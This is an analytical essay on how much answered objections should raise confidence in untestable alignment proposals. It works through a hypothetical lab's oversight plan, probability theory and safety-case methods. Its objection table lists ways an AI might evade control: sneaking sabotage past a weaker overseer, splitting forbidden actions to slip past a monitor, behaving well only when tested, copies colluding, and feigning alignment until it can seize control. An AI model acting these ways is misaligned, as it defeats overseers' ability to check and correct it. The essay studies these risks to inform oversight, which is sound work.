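# How much answering objections should raise confidence in alignment proposals that cannot be tested

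## What an objection-and-reply argument is, and why some alignment proposals cannot be tested

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend. Its hardest problems concern superhuman systems, which are more capable than the people who would have to check their work. Researchers have made many proposals for aligning these systems. For some proposals, the only conclusive test is to build the system and rely on it, and a failure at that point could be catastrophic. Defenders of such a proposal often support it instead with an objection-and-reply argument, in which they list the reasons it might fail and answer each one. How much should this kind of argument raise confidence that the proposal works?

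"Superhuman" can describe very different levels of ability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for systems that match or beat 99% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leaves the novel risks of superintelligence to future work. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent pessimists about alignment, worry about more advanced systems that are "smarter than humanity collectively", as quoted in Lawfare. A proposal could work for the first kind of system and fail for the second.

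### A proposal with twelve objections

A hypothetical laboratory wants to train an AI system that does scientific research better than any human. Its staff cannot reliably grade work of that standard, so they plan to have it graded by an older, weaker AI model, the overseer, which they have studied for a year and trust. Training rewards the new system for work that the overseer approves. Staff recheck a random sample of the overseer's decisions, and a monitoring program halts the new system if it attempts a forbidden action. The laboratory claims that the new system will keep acting as its developers intend once it does most of the laboratory's research and no person reads most of its output.

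Critics raise twelve objections and the laboratory answers them all.

| | Objection | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The overseer passes work whose errors are too subtle for it. | Staff plant subtle errors, and the overseer finds nearly all of them. |
| 2 | Staff who re-grade the overseer's decisions simply agree with it. | They give their own grade before they see the overseer's. |
| 3 | The overseer and the new system have the same blind spots. | The laboratory trained them on different data. |
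| 4 | The system splits a forbidden action into harmless-looking steps. | The monitor examines whole days of activity at once. |
| 5 | A thief copies the system and runs it without the overseer. | No employee can copy it alone. |
| 6 | Training rewards work that looks good, whether or not it is good. | Staff later compare some of the graded work with real results. |
| 7 | The system behaves well only when it detects a test. | Staff build the tests from records of real work. |
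| 8 | The system learns to talk the overseer into passing bad work. | The overseer receives finished work only, with no conversation. |
| 9 | The system's aims drift as it learns on the job. | Staff reset it every week. |
| 10 | Later systems outgrow the overseer. | Each generation will oversee the next, so the gap stays small. |
| 11 | Copies of the system cooperate against the laboratory. | They have no unmonitored way to communicate. |
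| 12 | The system behaves well until it is strong enough to seize control. | By then, good conduct will be a settled part of its character. |

An official must now decide whether the laboratory may rely on the system. The official has read the document and can find nothing wrong with any of the replies.

In real exchanges, a proposer can reply to every objection without resolving them all. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky criticized a plan by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to build a capable system out of many weaker ones. Yudkowsky could see no concrete setup in which the whole scheme worked. Christiano replied that Yudkowsky's objections were "all legitimate difficulties" and agreed with much of his account of them. A table that pairs each objection with a reply doesn't show which objections remain unresolved.

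### Why the decisive test is missing

The official mainly wants to know how the system will act once it could do great damage and nobody could stop it. One obstacle is that results from weaker systems may not transfer to that situation. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) argues that any theory of how to survive an AI system capable of killing everyone has to come from experiments that do not kill everyone when they go wrong, so those experiments must use weaker systems. A weaker system that reasons correctly will conclude that it could not win, so developers learn only how it behaves when rebellion is pointless. Yudkowsky compares this to testing whether someone can be trusted with a billion dollars by lending them ten, which an intelligent thief would return.

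Yudkowsky's engineering example is the Mars Observer, a probe that cost $813 million. NASA launched it in September 1992 and lost contact 330 days later, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidizer vapors leaked past a valve, built up in the feed lines over the eleven-month flight, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the relevant physics almost exactly, but no vacuum chamber on Earth would have reproduced eleven months of slow leakage in zero gravity.

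The other obstacle is that a failed trial may make a second one impossible. Engineers of the Viking 1 lander, for example, had foreseen trouble and built it to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982, an update meant to protect the battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. No further update could reach the lander, so the fault had disabled the means of repairing it. The laboratory's halting program is also a means of dealing with faults.

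This predicament is usually called the "first critical try", after Yudkowsky. *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (Carlsmith 2024) gives the example of sipping from a bottle of water. Someone killed by poison in the water could not learn from the mistake, but people drink without worrying because poison is very unlikely. Having only one try is therefore not alarming in itself. It becomes alarming if developers also cannot learn enough beforehand in settings where less is at stake. Sometimes people can, and Carlsmith gives the moon landing as an example. Carlsmith would also like to avoid the try altogether where possible, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough that no single AI system could ever take over. Preventing a group of systems from gaining that power together looks harder.

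Current tests give limited help with the question of transfer. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, models can now often detect when they are being tested, which makes the results less trustworthy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found too little evidence to determine whether and how the behavior of today's systems would scale up to a loss of human control. These limits also apply to evidence for pessimism. If staged tests are a poor guide to real use, a model's betrayal in a staged test is weak evidence that it would betray people in real use. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) also relays a comparison between research on scheming AI and the ape-language studies of the 1970s, with a warning that researchers may be too quick to credit their subjects with human-like strategy.

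### The case for learning by steps

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano accepts that there will be a first critical try but denies that developers must reach it ignorant. His central point is that no foreseeable way of building AI requires one great leap from weak systems to strong ones. Developers can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually rises, and they already have toy models of alignment failure to experiment on. They can also study deception early, including the worry behind objection 12, that a system will appear aligned to fool its developers. Yudkowsky had argued that a deceptive system would hide other problems. Christiano answers that this hardly changes the odds, because developers who fail to solve deception are doomed anyway, and those who solve it can go on to study the rest.

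DeepMind's plan rests on a similar assumption, which Shah and colleagues call approximate continuity. They expect that general capability will not make large jumps when its inputs, such as computing power and research effort, grow gradually, though they allow that progress could become very fast in calendar time. Without large jumps, developers can test the approach at each scale and correct any assumptions that have failed before moving to the next. The approach then has to cover only the next several scales. Shah and colleagues grant that a single jump from chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete would very likely bring some major unforeseen problem.

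*Alignment is not solved* (Leike 2026) also reports results from Anthropic's audits of its models, in which one AI agent sets up a scenario and tries to draw a model into misbehavior, and another AI model judges what happened. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than its predecessors from that May, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. Fairly simple additions to the training data and rewards had reduced one kind of misbehavior, agentic misalignment, to essentially zero. The improvement did not seem to come from models recognizing that they were being tested. When Anthropic removed a dataset that had made Opus 4.5 quick to recognize tests, the finished model recognized fewer of them and also misbehaved less.

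Leike hopes people will never have to align a superintelligence directly. They would instead need a model that is about as good as they are at alignment research, whose work they can still read, and that they have reason to trust with the next stage. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes that developers of early systems make it a top priority to catch a misaligned model and correct course, so that they can try again if an attempt fails.

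Both optimists acknowledge difficulties that matter to the official. Leike wrote in January 2026 that alignment was still "on easy mode", because people could read and understand what the models produced, and that the problem was unsolved beyond that point. Christiano expects that developers will be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so ordinary failures will not force them to solve it. For some of the highest-level questions, they will have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning, and this is where objection-and-reply arguments matter most.

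The two camps are closer than the tone of their exchanges suggests. Yudkowsky agrees that NASA learned a great deal from earlier probes, and that without them the Mars Observer would have failed sooner. The camps still disagree about how much of what developers learn from weaker systems will hold for stronger ones. In a reply to Yudkowsky's essay, Sam Marks called this a quantitative disagreement and said the essay did nothing to shift it. The disagreement may be hard to shift. In an exchange with Christiano ten years earlier, Yudkowsky (2016) was already nervous about whether anyone could test their difference of opinion before the critical stage.

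Continuity is a good reason to expect useful warnings, but a system's abilities can rise smoothly and still reach a point where an attempt to seize control would succeed instead of fail. Two systems on either side of that point could have nearly the same capabilities and face very different choices. Nobody has observed whether they would act differently.

A claim is untestable, in the narrow sense used here, if nobody can safely run the decisive test before making the decision that depends on it. Partial tests still exist for most proposals.

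### What the laboratory can test now

In the invented case, the laboratory can test its first five replies using systems it already has. It can plant errors for the overseer to find, check whether its staff ever disagree with the overseer, compare the two models' mistakes, try to slip a forbidden action past the monitor in small pieces, and hire someone to attempt the theft. The laboratory could fail any of these tests, so passing them is some evidence for its replies.

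Staff can partly test objections 6 to 9. They can compare graded work with real results, but only where the results arrive in time. Tests built from real records may fool today's models but not a more capable one. Staff can have today's models try to change the overseer's mind, but the model whose arguments matter does not exist yet. They can also measure how far a current system drifts in a week.

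The last three replies rest mostly on argument. Staff can use earlier generations of models to measure how well a weaker model oversees a stronger one, but only at capability levels where people could still check both. They can look for cooperation among copies of a current system, but they would learn little about copies able to hide it. For objection 12, they can stage a fake opportunity to seize control and watch what the system does. They learn something important if it tries to seize control, but if it declines, it may be well aligned or it may have recognized the test.

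So some measurement can support nine of the twelve replies. The official would still be wrong to treat the proposal as three-quarters confirmed, because if objection 12 is correct, the proposal fails even with perfect answers to the other eleven.

### Safety cases, red teams and kinds of doubt

Engineers in dangerous industries have for decades written safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date the safety case's formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. They criticize research on safety cases for advanced AI because it tends to justify release on the ground that the developer could find nothing wrong with the finished system. Aerospace systems, they point out, are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and testing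 is only one step among many. The laboratory's table could form part of a safety case but could not replace one, because answering doubts about a system does not explain why it would be safe.

Some of the objections may come from a red team, which is a group of people or AI systems assigned to find faults in a system or argument. Shah and colleagues would give a red team extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, because a real attacker might put in far more effort than the team does. They would also separate the team from the people who build the safeguards, so the two groups are less likely to share blind spots.

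Safety engineers call a reason for doubt a defeater. *Eliminative Induction* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2013) sorts defeaters by the part of an argument they attack. In its example, someone argues that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird and birds can fly. A rebutting defeater is a counterexample to the claim, such as that Tweety is a penguin. An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence, such as that Tweety is actually a bat. An undercutting defeater accepts the evidence but denies that the conclusion follows from it, such as that Tweety belongs to a species that flies but is too young to fly.

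Now suppose the laboratory argues that its system will act as intended in use because it did so in ten thousand supervised trials.

- A rebutting defeater would be a case in which the claim fails, such as a system whose aims have drifted after weeks on the job (objection 9).
- An undermining defeater would be that the trial records are wrong, because the overseer passed sabotaged work as sound (objection 1).
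- An undercutting defeater would be that the system really did behave well ten thousand times, and did so because it was too weak to gain from anything else (objection 12).

Repeating the trials helps very little against the undercutting defeater, since ten thousand more good results are what both sides expect.

An undercutting defeater can also be a doubt about whether the list of objections is complete. Goodenough and colleagues give the example of a keypad on a medical device, where the argument goes from "all identified design errors have been mitigated" to the conclusion that the keypad is safe. They note the doubt that some errors may not have been identified. They then score confidence by counting the doubts that engineers have eliminated, but this count includes only doubts that someone has raised. The laboratory's argument has the same weakness. It goes from "we have answered all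 twelve objections" to "the proposal works", and a thirteenth objection could invalidate that step.

### Three ways to be misled

A fatal flaw is a fault that would make the proposal fail at its purpose, whether or not anyone has noticed it. A proposal is sound if it has no fatal flaw. Even if all twelve replies are correct, the official can approve an unsound proposal because the critics never raised the fatal flaw. The critics' coverage is the chance that they raise a fatal flaw if there is one.

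The table can also include the flaw but give a wrong reply to it, which is wrongful dismissal. For example, objection 12 may be true, and the sentence about settled character may have persuaded people because it was well put and nobody could check it. Adding critics does not help much if the same people keep judging the replies by the same standards.

The remaining danger, which lies outside the document, is that sound proposals of this kind may be rare. If only a few in a hundred plans for overseeing a stronger system with a weaker one would work, then a plan with twelve good replies may still be more likely to fail than to succeed, because unsound plans can also have good replies. Before looking at the objections, the official needs to estimate how often such plans are sound. In probability theory this estimate is called the prior, and a single formula combines it with coverage and wrongful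 dismissal.

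## What probability theory says when no fatal objection is left standing

Physicists have faced a version of the official's problem. String theory is a proposed account of all matter and forces, but its characteristic effects are many orders of magnitude beyond the reach of present experiments. Some physicists trust it anyway, partly because a long search has found no other theory that does the same job. In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) asked whether such a failed search can be evidence at all.

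String theory doesn't predict whether physicists will find a rival to it, so Dawid and colleagues connected the theory to the search through an unknown quantity, the number of rivals that exist, found or not. If there are few, a search will probably fail, and string theory is also more likely to be right. Dardashti and Hartmann, in *Assessing Scientific Theories*, compare this to the link between yellow fingers and heart disease. Yellow fingers don't harm the heart, but they suggest that someone smokes, and smoking causes heart disease.

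Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, state the argument in a simplified form with four conditions:

- Nobody is certain beforehand how many alternatives exist.
- The theory never becomes more probable as the number of alternatives rises.
- A search never becomes more likely to fail as the number of alternatives rises.
- For someone who already knew the number, the result of the search would say nothing more about the theory.

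Under these conditions, a failed search raises the probability of the theory as long as the number of alternatives makes a real difference somewhere. To see why, take two possible numbers of alternatives, i and k, with i the smaller. Let y_i be the probability that exactly i alternatives exist, t_i the probability that the theory is right in that case, and f_i the probability that the search fails. Both t and f are at least as high for i as for k, so the product (t_i − t_k)(f_i − f_k) is never negative. Dawid and colleagues prove that a failed search supports the theory if the following sum, taken over all such pairs, is above zero:

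Σ y_i y_k (t_i − t_k)(f_i − f_k)

The result requires only one pair that differs in both t and f. It holds even if there may be infinitely many alternatives, and only someone certain that there are infinitely many can reject it on that ground.

### From missing rivals to missing objections

Eva and Hartmann extended the theorem from missing theories to missing arguments. Someone who has looked for a good argument for a claim and found none may count that against the claim. The official needs to do the reverse and count the lack of a good argument against a claim in its favor. Logicians call this the argument from ignorance and often present it as a fallacy, but Eva and Hartmann's theorem covers it too. Failing to find a good objection supports a proposal if critics would have been more likely to find one had more existed. As in the original theorem, the official must also be unsure how many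 good objections exist, and a larger number must make the proposal less likely to be sound.

The condition about finding flaws can easily fail in practice. If the laboratory's own staff wrote the twelve objections in an afternoon, they would probably have missed every fatal flaw, whether there was one or five. Dardashti and Hartmann similarly argue that physicists can appeal to a lack of alternatives only if they have seriously tried to explore the possible theories, which they don't commonly do.

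van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.’s [2015] No Alternatives Argument* questions the theorem's condition that a theory becomes less probable if other theories would also fit the data, since scientists do not pick their theories at random. The proof cannot convince the people it was meant for, those who think that only observations can support a theory, because they will reject this condition.

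Van Basshuysen also offers a counterexample with ten rival theories, each with a probability of 10%. Five of them imply some background claim. Ruling out one of the five makes the background claim less probable, and van Basshuysen argues that the other four should then drop to 9.9%, although they now have fewer rivals. This seems to count the same evidence twice. The background claim became less probable only because one of the five theories was ruled out, and ordinary updating raises each of the nine remaining theories to 11.1%. Van Basshuysen's nine final figures also add up to slightly more than 100%.

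The general complaint does not depend on that example, and it may be a fair criticism of string theory's defenders. It has much less force against the official, because a proposal with even one fatal flaw is unsound by definition, so the number of fatal flaws bears on whether the proposal is sound.

Eva and Hartmann themselves raise the more troublesome point that the same reasoning can support the opposite claim. The official has found no good argument that the laboratory's plan will fail. If the official has also found no good argument that it will work, that counts against the plan, and ignoring either absence would be "selective epistemic vision". The laboratory's table is open to this objection because it only answers doubts.

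Having no reason to believe that a plan has a fatal flaw is not enough to show that it has none. The laboratory could argue otherwise with an idea that Eva and Hartmann take from the philosopher N. R. Hanson. Nobody has to prove that green goblins don't exist, because the only possible proof is the lack of any reason to believe in them, and "this plan has no fatal flaw" is also a claim that something does not exist. Unlike goblins, though, fatal flaws are known to exist, since engineers have seen them in many untried plans. Independent evidence of soundness is also possible, such as a well-understood mechanism that would keep the system's aims stable, so its absence gives the official some evidence against the plan.

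Dawid and colleagues admit that a search can also fail because the problem is too hard, and that a failed search may support "this problem is beyond our current science" more strongly than it supports the theory. Their original proof assumes that the difficulty of the problem is unrelated to the number of alternatives. *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (Herzberg 2014) proves a more general theorem without this assumption and explores the argument's limits. The assumption would be a poor one in alignment, because an intricate plan for controlling a system smarter than its critics probably has more flaws than a simple plan, and its flaws are probably harder to see.

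Even when every condition holds, the theorem shows only that confidence should rise, not by how much. Menon (2018), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, objects that it cannot guarantee more than negligible support. Dawid replied that the starting beliefs needed for significant support are plausible in a successful research field. Physicists in such a field can check how often similar theories passed their later tests, and Dawid and colleagues suggest using that record to estimate how many alternatives a new theory is likely to have. They concede that philosophers have no such record. People who propose ways to align superhuman systems don't have one either.

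Support for a theory may also be far too weak to act on. Dardashti and Hartmann give the example of a theory whose probability rises from 1% to 5%. Philosophers would say the evidence confirms the theory, because it raises the theory's probability, but nobody should accept a theory that has only a 5% chance of being true.

### How large the support is

How much confidence should rise depends on how often an unsound proposal would pass the same examination. Suppose the official sees that every objection has a reply and that the judges have accepted every reply. Let s be the probability of this outcome for a sound proposal.

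Write c for the critics' coverage and r for the rate of wrongful dismissal. An unsound proposal reaches the same outcome if the critics miss its fatal flaw, with probability 1 − c, or if they raise it and the judges wrongly dismiss it, with probability c × r. These add up to 1 − c + cr, or 1 − c(1 − r). The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the outcome is for a sound proposal than for an unsound one:

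likelihood ratio = s / (1 − c(1 − r))

Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds. Suppose the official initially thinks 10% of such plans are sound, so the prior odds are 1 to 9. Suppose also that a sound plan always ends with every objection answered, so s = 1. If critics raise 70% of fatal flaws and judges wrongly dismiss 30% of those, an unsound plan survives 51% of the time. The ratio is then about 2, and the probability that the plan is sound rises from 10% to 18%.

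A much better examination, with 95% coverage and 5% wrongful dismissal, lets just under 10% of unsound plans survive. The ratio is then about 10, and the probability rises to 53%. These rates are illustrative, but experiments with critics have measured coverage, and the history of engineering provides some values for wrongful dismissal.

| Examination | Likelihood ratio | Prior of 1% becomes | Prior of 10% becomes | Prior of 50% becomes |
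|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.7, r = 0.3 | 2.0 | 2% | 18% | 66% |
| c = 0.95, r = 0.05 | 10.3 | 9% | 53% | 91% |
| c = 1, r = 0.3 | 3.3 | 3% | 27% | 77% |
| c = 1, r = 0.05 | 20 | 17% | 69% | 95% |

Two people can therefore agree about the quality of the examination and still reasonably disagree about whether to go ahead. With the better examination in the second row, a prior of 50% rises to 91%, and a prior of 1% rises to 9%.

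Improving only one part of a weak examination also helps less than expected. If the official raises coverage from 70% to 95% but keeps the same judges, the ratio rises from 2 to 3. Better judges with the same critics also raise it to 3. With either improvement alone, a prior of 10% rises to 25%, and with both it rises to 53%.

The third and fourth rows show the effect of a perfect search. As c approaches 1, the bottom of the fraction approaches r, so the ratio cannot exceed s/r. If judges wrongly accept three bad replies in ten, the ratio cannot exceed 3.3, however many critics there are. The official could hire five teams of critics, each with an independent 70% chance of raising the fatal flaw. At least one team would raise it 99.8% of the time, but if a single panel judges the replies, a prior of 10% rises only to 27%.

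Coverage limits the ratio in a similar way. If critics miss three fatal flaws in ten, the ratio cannot exceed 3.3 even when the judges never make a mistake. The official would need a ratio of 171 to get from a prior of 10% to 95% confidence. Fewer than one unsound plan in 171 could then survive the examination, so even with perfect critics, the judges would have to dismiss fatal objections less than 0.6% of the time.

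The formula does not include the number of answered objections. Answering 120 objections supports a laboratory's proposal no more than answering twelve, unless the longer list shows that critics searched in more places. A hundred variations on objection 4, about splitting a forbidden action into harmless steps, would leave coverage almost unchanged. They might also increase wrongful dismissal, because the judges would have less time for objection 12. The method described in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) is closer to what the official needs than a count, because it considers how far each doubt could lower confidence in the main claim and how likely the doubt is to hold up.

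The assumption that s = 1 is generous, because a sound plan can face a good question that nobody can answer yet, and a candid proposer will leave it open. If only half of sound plans finish with every objection answered, the weaker examination has a ratio of about 1, and a full set of accepted replies should leave the official's confidence roughly unchanged. This calculation assumes that an unsound plan can always meet the objections that miss its real flaw. If harmless but difficult questions trouble sound and unsound plans equally, the effect cancels out and the official can go back to s = 1. The official should worry if candid researchers tend to produce the sound plans and leave questions open, while other researchers answer every objection.

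### From soundness to risk

The official also needs to know how likely a catastrophe is. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, deal with scientific reports that conclude a disaster is extremely unlikely. Such a report gives the probability of disaster on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the soundness of the argument, and let P(X|A) mean the probability of X given A. Then

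P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not-A)P(not-A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument has a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it does. The second half of the formula is then one in a million, so the reader's estimate should be about a thousand times higher than the report's, with almost all of the risk coming from the possibility that the report is wrong.

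More than one argument in a thousand may be flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones.

To estimate P(A), Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. Lord Kelvin's theory was wrong when he put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years, because physicists did not yet know about heat from radioactive decay. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model neglected lithium-7's contribution, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

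The laboratory's argument has the same parts. Its theory is that rewarding approved work produces lasting good aims, and its model is that this overseer, with its random rechecks, supplies the right rewards. The calculations include the rate at which the overseer catches planted errors. Someone who is 70% sure of the theory, 80% sure of the model if the theory is right, and 90% sure of the calculations should be about 50% sure of the whole argument. Objection 12, that the system behaves well until it can seize control, applies to the theory, the part for which the laboratory has the least data.

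Ord and colleagues answer several objections to their method. One is that doubt about an argument could just as well lower the estimated risk as raise it. They agree in general, but when a report gives a tiny probability, practically any other value is higher. Another objection is that the method would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. They reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel. They also apply the method to their own paper. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take reports at face value, the estimate in the example still rises a hundredfold, to about one in ten million.

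The same formula works for the laboratory if A means that the proposal is sound. Even a sound plan might end in disaster because of theft or careless staff, so let P(X|A) be 0.01. Let P(A) be 0.5, which is close to the result of the better examination. If an unsound plan would lead to catastrophe half the time, then

P(X) = 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.255

or about 26%. Nearly all of this comes from the chance that the plan is unsound. Eliminating every risk from theft and carelessness would only bring the total down to 25%.

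The last input, the chance of catastrophe if the plan is unsound, has the most influence and the least evidence behind it. Ord and colleagues call it the hardest part of the formula to estimate, even for particle physics. A machine can be safe even if the argument for its safety is flawed. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in its safety argument. The argument relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but observers could only find themselves on a surviving planet, however rare such planets were. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

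People who expect warning signs and second chances, as Christiano does, could give the last input a low value. At 0.1, the laboratory's total risk is about 6%. Yudkowsky expects a failure with a sufficiently powerful system to be final, which suggests a value near 1. At 0.9, the total is about 46%. The replies in the table do little to settle which value is right, because most concern whether the plan has a flaw, not what would happen if it did.

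The official can at least work backward from an acceptable risk, as Ord and colleagues did for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. They supposed that society would accept an expected 1,000 deaths and that the collider's safety argument had one chance in 10,000 of being flawed. The chance that the collider would destroy the Earth if the argument was flawed would then have to be below 0.15%, and they thought it too bold to assume a value that low without a substantial argument. If the official will accept a total risk of 1%, the chance of catastrophe from an unsound plan must be no more than 1%, and somebody would have to argue for that figure separately.

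### What a second argument adds

Ord and colleagues argue that although any argument might be flawed, adding a second, independent one reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion, because both would have to fail at once. Their example is a 2008 analysis of whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. It gave three arguments, each covering the case where the previous ones fail. First, several physical theories imply that such a black hole would decay almost at once. Second, a black hole that did survive would probably keep its electric charge, in which case natural collisions would already have revealed the danger. Third, even if black holes were stable and uncharged, either the Earth would take longer to disappear than its natural lifetime, or astronomers would see dense stars dying much younger than they do.

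Safety engineers call this a multi-legged argument. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, worked out how much confidence a second leg can add. In their example, each leg rests on an assumption with a 10% chance of being false. Even if the assumption is true, the evidence leaves a 10% chance that the claim is false. They cautiously treat the claim as false whenever all the assumptions behind it fail, so a single leg gives 81% confidence in the claim.

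How much a second leg of the same quality helps depends on how often both assumptions fail together. If the assumptions are independent, both fail 1% of the time and confidence rises to 89.1%. If both fail 5% of the time, confidence rises only to 85.5%. If they always fail together, the second leg adds nothing. More evidence for the original leg can also raise confidence only so far, because even perfect evidence leaves the 10% doubt about the assumption.

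Bloomfield and Littlewood doubt that real assumptions are independent. Engineers who discover that one of their assumptions was false have learned that they don't understand the system well, and should trust their other assumptions less.

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, studied a more detailed case, in which two arguments, or "legs", support the claim that a piece of safety software fails less than once in a thousand demands. The first leg is a run of 4,602 tests without a failure, which is convincing only if the method for recognizing failures works. The second is a mathematical check that the program meets its specification, which is convincing only if the specification is right. In their most encouraging example, each leg alone leaves a 12% doubt about the claim, and the two together leave 4.5%.

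That example starts from favorable beliefs. It gives a 10% chance that the specification and the test method are both wrong, compared with 17.5% if their errors were independent, so an error in one makes an error in the other less likely. In another example, the chance that both are wrong is also 10%, but it would be only 4% if the errors were independent. There, testing alone leaves a doubt of 7.4%, and adding the mathematical check reduces it only to 6.2%.

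Littlewood and Wright also found cases in which good news from a second leg lowers confidence. In one, testing raises confidence from 80% to 99.96%, and a successful mathematical check then lowers it to 96.7%. In their model, any program passes a check against a wrong specification. A pass therefore makes a wrong specification more likely, and programs built to a wrong specification tend to be less reliable. They allow that experts may never hold beliefs like these. Still, an official who isn't sure how strict the judges are should be similarly uneasy when the judges accept all twelve replies, because strict judges would probably have sent one or two back.

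The laboratory's second leg could be an argument that its monitoring and halting program would prevent a catastrophe even if the new system's aims were bad. Suppose this argument also has an even chance of being sound and that, as before, the chance of catastrophe is 1% if at least one argument is sound and 50% if both fail. If the two arguments are independent, the chance that both fail is 25%, and the total risk falls from 26% to 13%.

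The two arguments are unlikely to be independent. The laboratory tested both the overseer and the monitor on systems weaker than the one it plans to use, so both arguments assume that the results will carry over. Suppose this assumption has a 40% chance of being false, in which case both arguments fail. If each argument still has an even chance of being sound, both now fail 42% of the time, and the second reduces the risk only from 26% to 21%.

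## Counting answered doubts in safety cases

Goodenough and colleagues score confidence by counting eliminated doubts, a method that suits the laboratory's table almost perfectly. They call it eliminative argumentation. The idea goes back to Francis Bacon, who complained in 1620 about people who drew conclusions just by listing favorable instances. Goodenough and colleagues use the example of a keypad to show how the method works.

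### Four out of six

The engineers want to show that the keypad's design won't lead people to enter wrong values. They start by asking what would make them doubt this, and name three design errors. A user may press two keys at once, different users may read the markings differently, and a single press may register twice. The engineers then need to rule out each error, which for the second means showing that the markings are unambiguous.

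The engineers would doubt that if experts found an ambiguity when reviewing the design, or if users made mistakes because of one. They have evidence against both, since the review found no ambiguities and the logs show no user errors. But they can doubt the evidence too, so they replace the two general doubts with six specific ones.

| Evidence | Doubt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expert review | The experts reviewed an old version of the design. | Eliminated |
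| Expert review | The review process was deficient. | Eliminated |
| User logs | The logs are inaccurate. | Eliminated |
| User logs | There were too few trials to expose every ambiguity. | Eliminated |
| User logs | The users were not typical. | Open |
| User logs | The conditions of use were not typical. | Open |

The engineers have eliminated four of the six doubts, so they report their confidence as "4|6", read "four out of six". They could keep raising doubts forever, but they stop at a statement that nobody could credibly dispute. For example, they eliminate the doubt about the review process by stating that the process followed accepted practice.

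In *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012) warn readers not to treat the score as a fraction. A score of 2|4 differs from 1|2 because it leaves two doubts open instead of one. A score of 0|4 means that nobody has eliminated a doubt yet, not that the claim is false. They call a full score "total confidence", but it means only that no identified doubt remains. They say it has "little or nothing to do with" the probability that the claim is true.

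With all 12 replies accepted, the laboratory can report total confidence in its plan on this scale, written 12|12. Under the weaker examination in the previous section, the plan had an 18% chance of being sound after the same 12 replies were accepted.

Goodenough and colleagues advise readers to look at the open doubts and pay less attention to the total. This is good advice at 4|6, because engineers can see from the two open doubts that they need to run trials with more typical users in more typical conditions, but at 12|12 there are no open doubts to look at.

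### The doubt about the list itself

The 4|6 covers only doubts about the markings. The doubt that some design errors remain unidentified is one level higher, beside the three errors. It should worry the official most, so the official should ask what could eliminate it.

Sometimes it is possible to list every doubt. In another example, Goodenough and colleagues look for errors in a small program made of four blocks. They consider only errors that make a block fail every time it runs. One successful test runs through three of the blocks, which gives a score of 3|4. Someone could object that the engineers have overlooked a fifth block, but they can answer by analyzing the code, since a program has a definite number of blocks.

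A keypad has no such inventory of possible errors. The engineers could say they used an accepted method to look for errors, just as they said the review followed accepted practice. This answer is somewhat persuasive for keypads, because people have used them for decades and designers have learned what goes wrong. Alignment researchers have no comparable experience with superhuman systems, so they can't know whether any method would find most failures.

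Goodenough and colleagues accept that nobody will ever identify every possible doubt, and that people eventually decide they have dealt with enough. Even if the engineers added the doubt about completeness to their score, it would count as one doubt among many, and the laboratory's score would fall only from 12|12 to 12|13, which still looks excellent.

### Rankings treated as counts

The notation comes from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who used it for something stricter. The NASA report *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation* (Graydon, 2016) explains what changed when safety engineers adopted it.

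Cohen's example is von Frisch's research on whether bees can tell colors apart. Von Frisch trained bees to find sugar on blue cardboard, then had to check that they were not relying on something else, such as shape or smell. In Cohen's theory, each field has a list of such variables, ordered from most to least likely to overturn a claim. Each test varies the next item on the list along with all the earlier ones, so a claim graded 3|5 has passed every test that a claim graded 2|5 has passed, plus one more.

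The grades rank claims of the same kind, but they don't show how far apart the claims are. The grades can't be added together, and only zero and full marks can be compared across fields. Cohen considered counting the tests that a claim had passed but rejected the idea, partly because one test can matter more than several others. For a claim about birds' plumage, for example, whether the birds are mating may matter more than the temperature.

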